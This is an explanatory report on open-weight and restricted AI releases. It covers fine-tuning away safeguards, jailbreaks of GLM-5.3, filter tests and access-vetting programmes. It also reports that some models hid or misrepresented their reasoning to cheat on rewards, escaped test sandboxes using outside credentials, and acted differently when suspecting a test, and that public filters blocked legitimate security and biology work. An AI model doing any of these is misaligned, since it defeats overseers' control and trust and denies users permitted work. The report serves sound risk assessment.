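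The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

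The hacking version barely improved, despite practising on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated computer networks. It mostly failed at general skills, such as managing its time and using tools, which extra hacking practice did little to improve. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of some code, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

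OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" level of risk. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give its competitors' models the same extra training. But the data OpenAI used for that training was limited and its tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, though SecureBio's tests provide some outside confirmation. The company could justify the release because gpt-oss was not capable enough to be very dangerous. The model's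 safeguards had failed completely, so the same test on a much stronger model could show that its release would be too dangerous.

A developer might build a more durable safeguard by keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first removed documents containing biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for suspicious terms, and in some versions they then used a small language model to select which flagged documents to remove. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and used less than 1% of the total computing power.

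The standard multiple-choice test is an imperfect measure of what the models knew, because a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, while guessing among the four options should give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second version in which the model could not compare the options. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

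The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models still scored poorly after up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on harmless text did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the best earlier safeguards.

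A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, and none of the defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues argue that people who can look up the information themselves get less extra help from a model. The models tested were far weaker than today's frontier models, and the tests covered facts about biology, not practical laboratory work.

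Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology documents in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Half of the documents on a large subject are probably still enough to learn from. Hacking is harder to filter out than facts about pathogens, because much of it consists of ordinary programming skill. The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot AI trained without cybersecurity data still solved most of the hard security problems in the company's test.

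More recent work has not solved the problem. A preprint found that no current approach withstands all tampering, according to an October article in MIT Technology Review summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, and that the model could still perform most normal tasks. Risk assessments should therefore assume that attackers can use everything a published model has learned.

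### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

The capability gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can carry out a kind of attack, its developer can let defenders use it before attackers can download an equally capable open model. To measure the gap, testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that matches the newest open one, and count the months between their releases.

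*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at 70 short security tasks, which ranged from problems for technically minded beginners to ones for people with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February.

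The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. None of them had staff defending it, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

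The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, also examined GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the results of many tests into a single scale, using a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a gap of six months, and Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a gap of four months.

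The research institute Epoch AI put the overall gap at four months in May 2026. Zhang cites an earlier Epoch estimate of six months to a year. The estimates broadly suggest a gap of months that has been shrinking, but its size varies widely between tasks. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in per cent. The closed models ran without their hosts' usual filters, and Anthropic offered the last one, Claude Mythos Preview, only to vetted users.

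| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public code | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
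| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a web browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scored close to 100% in mathematics, so the test could not reveal any gap between them. The differences are much larger on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Developers can train their models for public tests, and the answers to those tests may end up in the training data by accident. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

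The scoring method can also affect how dangerous a model appears. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and gives credit for partial progress towards an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, well above GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in a joint American and British test K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker who needs a complete attack therefore gains less from K3 than its score suggests.

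Open models can lead closed ones at one part of an attack and trail at another. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

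A cheaper model can also make up for some lack of skill, because an attacker can afford more attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the costs per task were:

- $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2
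- $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro

At 28 cents each, 367 attempts at a task would cost about $103, though a harder task would use more tokens and cost more. Extra attempts don't help if the model lacks a necessary skill. Defenders can also search their own code at the same low prices.

### GLM-5.3 and recorded misuse

The most detailed evidence that a published model has added serious risk comes from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April but let only trusted defenders use it. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did about as well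 on this test.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks from an internal test that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both failed completely, and it succeeded at 4% of them. In another test, Kumari reports, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40. A criminal could therefore use such a model to attack people who haven't yet installed a patch, without having to discover a new flaw.

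Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 "significantly" increases what malicious users can do, but acknowledged that the model can also help defenders.

Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion and that running GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power. The tests also took place in isolated environments, not on live systems. However, others broadly agree about the model's abilities. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Z.ai itself published high scores and delayed releasing the weights because of the risk.

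There is much less evidence of actual harm. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, takes this observation from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and thinks it weakens the case for banning them. This is a reason to doubt that publishing such a model immediately causes a wave of attacks. But a month is a short time, many victims say nothing, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. In August, for example, Axios reported that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found "open-source AI agents" behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The report did not name the model, and open-source agent software can also run on a closed model.

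Misuse of closed models is much better documented. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that relied on Claude, and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025), the group targeted government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The cases involved China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

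These records don't show that closed models cause more harm than open ones, because Anthropic can monitor Claude, whereas Z.ai cannot see how people use downloaded copies of its models. A comparison would also need to account for how many people use each model. The records do show that some skilled attackers chose a closed model despite the chance of being caught, perhaps because it was better than anything they could download. If so, more of them may switch to open models as the gap narrows, and developers would then detect fewer attacks even if just as many occurred.

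### Can AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

Researchers can test whether a model helps people do harmless laboratory work that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. Testing weapon-making itself would be unethical. Hong and colleagues published the main randomised trial of this kind in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

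In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The estimate's uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

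Those results are less alarming than the scores on written tests, where models often do about as well as experts. A person with good instructions must still handle cells without contaminating them and notice when something has gone wrong. Kapoor and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that lack of information might not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. They cited two studies in which language models gave people little more relevant information than the internet did.

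The trial compared AI with the internet, so it is relevant to both published and hosted models. If the best models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, publishing the weights of a similar model would not have added much risk. The trial is weaker evidence about people with some training, who might make better use of the advice. So few participants finished in either group that it could also have missed a real benefit from AI.

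No comparable laboratory trial appears to have been done with 2026 models, which are considerably more capable. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models it tested, but it checked the answers only for detail, not for correctness. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

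### A rising baseline

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the best model already available. Each developer can correctly say that its own release adds little risk, but together the releases raise the attacker's chance by twenty points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem when they defended the release of gpt-oss, and advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the marginal risk.

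In the summer of 2026 the steps were much larger. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in June, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in August. The last figure is Z.ai's own and may not be strictly comparable with CAISI's. GLM-5.3 added 33 points compared with GLM-5.2, but because Moonshot had already released K3, Z.ai could claim an addition of only 22. Compared with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 added almost nothing, but few attackers could have used Mythos Preview. A developer can therefore make the same release look safe or dangerous by choosing a different baseline.

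A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem because it does not move when a competitor publishes a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues thought that if progress continued, even small open models might eventually reach that level. They wanted developers to find safeguards that users cannot train away, and society to invest in better defences before then.

But a fixed limit doesn't show what withholding a particular model would achieve. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2's weights in June, attackers could have downloaded the more capable Kimi K3 six weeks later.

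## How does access restricted to vetted users work?

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for the public can still let selected users access it on the developer's servers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did this with models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They mostly chose organisations that run or defend important systems, hoping these organisations would fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

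### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement in *Structured Access* and developed much of its theory there. A model is both information and a tool. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool under set conditions but keeps the information, mainly the weights, private.

The conditions include "use controls", which determine who may use the model and for what. Examples are trained refusals and checks on applicants. The developer also needs to control modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain or rebuild the model can get around the other conditions. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen each order in case the customer wants to make a weapon and don't let customers handle the printer.

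Withholding only part of the information about a model rarely works as well as hosting the model. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate any. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the complete model. A host can allow some uses and refuse others. OpenAI let GPT-3 customers extract keywords from documents, banned them from producing spam, and judged proposals for social media posts case by case.

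In 2026, developers added the idea of giving defenders access first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises its members a "critical head start" against cyberattacks. A head start helps only if defenders use it to repair their systems and attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere in the meantime.

### From the first test to wider access

Anthropic has published the most detail about its process. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview, a general model announced on 7 April 2026, found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), the company feared that attackers would exploit a broad release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, adds that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of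 such a model. The decision to restrict access therefore depended on the available safeguards as well as the model's abilities. The programmer Simon Willison said the restriction "sounds necessary".

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic preferred organisations whose software many others rely on, because one repair by Apple or Microsoft protects everyone who installs the update. When it admitted about 150 more in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

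Applicants now go through a more regular procedure. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on its other models for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three resulting tiers. The "red teams" in the table are staff who attack an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
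|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised mock attacks, and building the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
| Specialized Access | Also mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

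An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red teams must supply more. A small testing firm, for example, may need a year-old business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Organisations must also confirm that they protect their accounts with a second login step and replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

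Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Members may work only on their own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Google forbids Fairwind members to share or resell access and requires them to track which employees use it. Anthropic at first required confidentiality from Glasswing members. It relaxed this rule within about a month so that they could publish the flaws they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

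Anthropic monitors members by storing their data, with exemptions for some organisations, and its automatic filters block requests beyond a member's tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the filters by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multi-stage attacks and letting it try each one five times. With the public safeguards, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they interrupted none, and the model completed 34.

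That last result is a success rate of 68%, close to the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports without any safeguards. The filters still block red teams from a few extreme actions, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise, Anthropic relies on choosing trustworthy members and on noticing afterwards if any prove untrustworthy.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also widen access without letting more people prompt the model. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs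 but cannot ask the model for an attack. This goes further than Shevlane's scheme because customers receive the model's output without operating the model themselves.

### Four restricted releases

| Release | Start (2026) | Who got restricted access | Stated reason | What the public received at first | How access later changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing | No safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse | No access to the model | About 150 more organisations in June; three-tier programme for newer Mythos models in October; Mythos 5.2 on a US government cloud by 1 December |
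| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing members got Mythos 5 | To offer the model widely while blocking risky cybersecurity work | Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards | Both offline from 12 June under a government order, then restored in stages; version 5.2 in November blocks fewer requests |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A small group of testers got the full cybersecurity functions | OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "Critical" | A version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests | OpenAI said at launch that it planned to expand access and loosen the safeguards |
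| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Governments and trusted partners in the Fairwind Program | Safety concerns and further testing | No access for two weeks | Opened to paying API customers and subscribers in mid-October; introductory prices due to double after 30 November |

The table shows a move from withholding whole models to withholding some of their functions. In April the public could not use Mythos Preview. By November anyone could use the model behind Mythos 5.2 under the name Fable 5.2, with filters that screen each request. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

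The pairing gives most people a better model sooner, but the restriction depends on how well the filters work. Anyone who gets past them can use the restricted model, whereas in April an attacker would have had to break into a member's account or Anthropic's systems. The government order in June cited a reported way to bypass the safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

Google restricted Argon for the shortest time. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* says that almost nobody could use the model at launch, while Google kept testing it. Google still reserves a separate line of cybersecurity models for some Fairwind members.

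### What the first users found and repaired

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

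In October Anthropic raised the total for April to July to at least 129,000 verified flaws. This figure comes from 33 organisations that sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Outsiders can check few of these flaws because companies avoid publishing details before they have a fix.

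Anthropic's own search of open-source software is a better check. By May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

Repairs have gone much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious open-source flaws, and they had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. In October, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported over 9,300 patches and about 134,500 flaws found by Anthropic and its partners, a patch rate of roughly 7%. The true rate may be higher, because developers sometimes fix a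 flaw without announcing it, but most of the known flaws probably remained open. That month, when it announced further help for defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

It is less clear how much of this work required Mythos. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, good outside evidence that it was better than its predecessors. But in Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3%. Both models' training data may have included some of these flaws. A vetted defender using an ordinary Claude model with relaxed safeguards could probably find most of what Mythos finds.

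An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found. Those missed flaws may still matter, since an attacker needs only one. Mythos may also save labour. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports the consultancy Booz Allen's claim that one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Booz Allen took part in the programme, and nobody has published an independent comparison.

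### Who loses from restriction

Glasswing reached about 200 organisations in its first two months. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. The first members were mostly large companies with their own security staff. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers had to wait for these members to find and fix flaws in shared software.

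Access has since become much easier. An independent researcher with a paid Claude subscription can apply for the lowest tier, though even skilled individuals still can't get Red Team Access. Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) shows that the company, which makes office intranets, had joined the program by late October. Anthropic also offers free scans and $35 million in credits for open-source security. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a smaller scheme for American state, local and tribal governments.

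Some defenders hesitate to use restricted models for reasons that vetting cannot remove. CERT-In, an Indian government cybersecurity agency, received access to Mythos but has limited it to small experiments. An official told The Indian Express that the agency was wary of sending sensitive government data to servers it doesn't control (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*).

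The filters also refuse legitimate work by people outside the programmes, as Hugging Face found in July. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced people without making anyone safer. Fable also blocks most biology research, so biologists need to apply to a separate programme.

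Restricted access lets a private company decide whom to trust. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company decides. Google gave a cybersecurity model to governments and trusted partners in July without publishing how it chose them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). For its highest tier, Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. That adds a public check, but it may not reassure applicants from other countries. The Indian Express cites a *Financial Times* report from June that Anthropic was helping America's National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, so access has not been purely for defence.

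Shevlane anticipated the complaint about private power and replied that governments could set the rules for access, as they do for alcohol sales, or that an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who may use each one. He also doubted that publishing weights spreads power evenly, because it frees each user to do as they like but gives the public no say over what others do, and powerful organisations may benefit most. His example is handcuffs, which mainly help the police even when shops sell them widely. Because access programmes could deepen the inequality between institutions, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends a standard procedure for admitting researchers, but Anthropic and Google still write their own rules.

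### How much time does a restriction buy?

The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, which suggests roughly how long a restriction can hold attackers back. Counting from 7 April, attackers should have been able to download a model like Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, that is, in December at the earliest.

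| Open-weight model | Weights released (2026) | Time since 7 April | Comparison with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 67 days | Much weaker at building attacks |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 111 days | Closer, but could not complete a browser attack in a joint American and British test |
| GLM-5.3 | End of August | Just under five months | About equal at building complete browser attacks |

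Some people thought the time had run out in June. In *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*, Sivesind (2026) concluded that restricting Mythos had not slowed attackers much. But the independent test he cites, by the security company Semgrep, covered only one kind of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, and Claude Code scored 32% to 37%. Claude Code is available to the public, so the result is weak evidence of how GLM-5.2 compares with Mythos. Sivesind also warned that no one had independently confirmed Z.ai's broader claims to have matched Mythos.

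GLM-5.3 is a much better candidate, because Anthropic's own researchers found that it built complete attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview. The restriction therefore gained nearly five months, which is within the range that the institute's estimate implies but at least three months less than Anthropic expected in June. This figure rests mainly on one test of browser attacks, and Mythos Preview may have kept its lead longer in other kinds of work.

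Five months is not long for finding and repairing software flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually give its owner 90 days before publishing it. A flaw had to be reported by about 2 June for those 90 days to end before GLM-5.3 came out. The first 50 partners therefore had eight weeks to find flaws and still leave the usual time for repairs. The next 150 joined on 2 June, as those eight weeks ended. The organisations that Anthropic admitted in October joined after anyone could download a model about as good as Mythos Preview at building such attacks.

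Those later members did get newer models, which are ahead of anything attackers can download, and a developer can keep renewing that lead by giving them newer models still. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so by the same calculation open-weight developers would match it between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. Google's two weeks with Argon were too short to help defenders much, since patching a single serious flaw takes about that long, but they gave Google more time for testing.

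### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model entirely internal. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said these models were far more capable than the public ones and had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

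The sources said they were afraid partly because developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch the cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Outsiders can't check these claims because the sources are anonymous and the models are secret.

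Other evidence suggests that the concern is reasonable. An internal OpenAI prototype was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a model can do harm without any customer using it. Anthropic has tested its Mythos models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

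An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI told her that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Internal deployment prevents misuse by customers, but the company still runs the model, often with access to the company's code and computers, and thieves can still try to steal the weights. Fewer people are also able to notice a problem. The AI Security Institute and the testing organisation METR examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. If a developer never plans to release a model, outside testers will see it only if the developer invites them for some other reason or a government requires it.

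## How do developers of open-weight models decide what to withhold?

Developers that publish weights have to judge the risks correctly before release, because they can't fix a mistake by tightening filters or closing accounts, as developers that host their models can. Until recently, the leading Chinese companies disclosed little about how they made this judgment. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nine of these companies had released 857 models in recent years, and only 3.6%, about 31, came with published safety test results.

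On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy setting out the conditions under which it would withhold the weights of future models. The document is in the transparency section of DeepSeek's website, and its Chinese title means "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and Exame (2026) points out that the company has not announced plans to close any particular model.

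### DeepSeek's earlier promises

DeepSeek had made general promises about safety before. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed commitments in December 2024 to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models could and could not do, and to set up teams or committees responsible for safety.

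In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly assessed the most serious risks of its models. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* reports that the company did not publish the findings. That December DeepSeek released the weights of V3.2, which it described as slightly behind the best American models. The model's documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests.

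Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised this omission. The newsletter accepted that DeepSeek might have run tests privately, and thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous. But it argued that a developer who doesn't test won't notice when a model does become dangerous, and that after publication it is too late. It gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered only after its release could produce sexual images of children. Copies still circulate, although the original is no longer available.

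### Four dangers and three levels

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. The list closely resembles the one in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

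In each area DeepSeek plans to test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards work. 刘 explains that the company distinguishes a model that is merely able to deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction is more useful for a hosted model than a downloadable one, because anyone with the weights can train new tendencies into their copy.

DeepSeek approves hosted access and downloads separately, so approval to offer a model on its website doesn't cover publishing the weights. In a statement quoted by Exame, the company wrote that the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it. For downloads, the conditions depend on how the model compares with models other developers have already released.

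| Level | How the new model compares in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as capable as the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Also a "red line" analysis, strict measures to reduce the risk, approval by the company's ethics committee, and consideration of a staged release |
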